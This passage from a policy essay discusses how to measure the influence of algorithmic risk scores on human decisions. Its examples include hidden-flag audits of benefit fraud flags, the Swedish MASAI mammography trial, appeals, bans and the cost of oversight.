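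To hide the flag, the office also has to show "no score available" on both flagged claims and a random sample of unflagged ones. Officers may take a blank screen to mean the tool found nothing wrong, and if the message appears only on flagged claims, they will soon work out what it means. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, researchers encouraged workers to check the algorithm for each child and write down either the score or "No Score".

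Officers who see flags on half their cases may learn what the tool looks for and apply it to the other half, so comparing the two halves would understate the tool's influence. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to design experiments in which people use a tool repeatedly. An office could instead show flags to some officers and hide them from others, but it would need many more cases because officers differ in how strict they are.

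Suppose the audit finds 58 refusals among the 290 claims with hidden flags and 87 among the 290 with visible ones. Showing the flag raised refusals by 10 percentage points, give or take 7. The office then investigates all 145 refusals and finds 8 wrong ones in the hidden-flag group and 25 in the visible-flag group. Showing the flag therefore led to about 12 more correct refusals and 17 more wrong ones. Using the earlier costs of 20 units for a missed fraud and 40 for wrongly stopping a payment, this avoided 240 units of cost and added 680. The 12 extra correct refusals could easily be due to chance, but the increase in wrong ones probably isn't. The office should stop showing the flag to officers who decide on payments, or change how they use it.

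### When hiding a score would be wrong

An office can usually accept six weeks of hiding flags that might stop someone's benefits, because this mostly puts public money at risk. But hiding a warning can put a person in danger, so it would be hard to justify hiding an extreme risk rating from Spanish police who were deciding whether to guard a woman.

*Better Together?* shows that researchers have withheld scores even in child protection, where mistakes can be very serious. This is defensible if nobody knows whether the score helps, because giving it to everyone would also be an experiment, but without a comparison group. It becomes much harder to defend as evidence of a benefit builds up. After the trial ended, the tool became available for all newly referred children. Imai and colleagues mention similar experiments with bail guidelines in Manhattan and Philadelphia decades ago.

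An office can reduce the risk by leaving out the highest scores and agreeing in advance when to stop. It can also hide fewer flags. If it hides one in ten, it needs only about 144 hidden flags for the same statistical power, but it also needs about 1,300 visible ones, so the audit takes nearly four months.

If hiding even a few scores is unacceptable, officers can record their own decisions before seeing the scores. The office can then count how often they change their minds, although people may stick to an answer they have just written down. It can also give officers copies of closed cases, some with scores and some without, but officers may be more or less careful when nothing depends on the answer. The office can avoid both problems by comparing cases just above and below a threshold, but this covers only borderline cases.

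*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a silent trial, in which researchers ran Google's mammography software on 9,266 cases at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service without letting it affect anyone's care. They found that the new data differed from the data in an earlier study, and that the threshold needed adjusting. This was useful to know before the software had any authority, but the trial couldn't show how radiologists would react to it.

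### How a mammography tool gained authority

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers openly gave an AI score more authority and tested the change on about 106,000 women. They randomly assigned the women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and gave the radiologists advice on the images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

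The score therefore determined how many radiologists read a mammogram, but it couldn't clear anyone by itself. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. We would expect about that drop if 12 in every 100 mammograms scored 10, since radiologists would do 112 readings instead of 200.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, without a significant rise in false positives. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

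The researchers also followed the women to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, because finding more cancers at screening wasn't enough to justify removing the second reader. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and a single reader might have missed dangerous ones. Gommers and colleagues published the results in The Lancet in January 2026. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could have been due to chance. The trial was designed to establish that the new method wasn't substantially worse, not that it prevents interval cancers.

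Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Finding more harmless cancers would also raise that percentage, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. The cancer prevention panel thinks this is unlikely to explain the difference, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. The trial hasn't yet shown whether fewer women die in the AI group.

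The MASAI trial tested fewer readers and the software's advice together, so it can't separate their effects. It used version 1.7 of the software. In Norwegian data, version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Upgrading therefore changes which women the same rule sends to two readers, even if it is an improvement. A clinic that upgrades should check how many women score 10 and which cancers the software misses. A service that wanted to leave low-scoring mammograms unread would need a new trial, because MASAI did not test that.

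*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the software could only add scrutiny. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. A high AI score could then send the mammogram to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design protects the radiologists' independent judgment but doesn't save them any reading.

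### Appeals and bans

People who know about a score and can contest it may reveal a use that officials never declared. The UK now relies heavily on such challenges. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the data protection regulator, which describes the new law as "a right of challenge with safeguards" in place of a prohibition that had exceptions.

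Appeals correct individual mistakes, but few people appeal, so an office should also check some of the decisions that nobody contests. If 6,000 refusals a year go unappealed, and the office finds that 10 of a random 200 were wrong, it can estimate that about 300 people were denied money they were owed. Somebody still has to act on the pattern of errors. Robodebt continued even though people repeatedly won appeals against it.

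Bans make sense for uses that would be unacceptable however accurate the score was. The bans Canada proposed in 2024 included one on police action against people "based only" on a predicted probability of crime. An officer could get around that wording by adding a second reason, which is also the problem with "solely" in European law. A ban on a specific act, such as stopping a payment before a person has read the file, is easier to enforce. Lawmakers also need to consider what people will do instead, as the bans on credit checks in hiring showed.

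### Cost, paperwork and worse human decisions

These checks cost money. In the influence audit, officers would have reviewed the 580 claims anyway, but investigating 145 refusals for two hours each would take one person about eight weeks. That much work is reasonable for an office that can stop thousands of people's payments, but not for a small office that uses a score to sort its post. Canada's approach of scaling duties to impact is sensible, though its questionnaire needs work. Small offices could also share the cost of testing a tool's accuracy, but each would still have to measure influence separately because time limits for officers differ between offices.

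Reviews can also become paperwork. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises a completed Canadian assessment for yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes are very high, that leave no room for explanation. According to the World Privacy Forum, officials suggest that assessments improve when legal and subject specialists work on them with technical staff. A department can complete any questionnaire without making its officers better at catching false flags, so it would probably help more to require measures that can show failure, such as the share of test cases that officers got wrong, and to decide in advance what happens if the results are bad.

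A harder objection to answer is that strict rules may protect worse human decisions. The trial's figures suggest that if Sweden had required two readers for every mammogram, screening would have found about 140 fewer cancers per 100,000 women and used nearly twice as many readings. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that people can oversee it, but a rule that requires evidence only for the new method favours the old one, however bad it is.

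Regulators can avoid much of this by allowing a new use of a score in a random share of cases and comparing the results with those of the people who decide now. The comparison should include how quickly mistakes are corrected under each method. Trials take time, however. MASAI's main results came out in 2026, and the software it tested already has a newer version. An office can use a shorter trial when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, as when a tool approves small payments, but not when a tool can stop someone's income.
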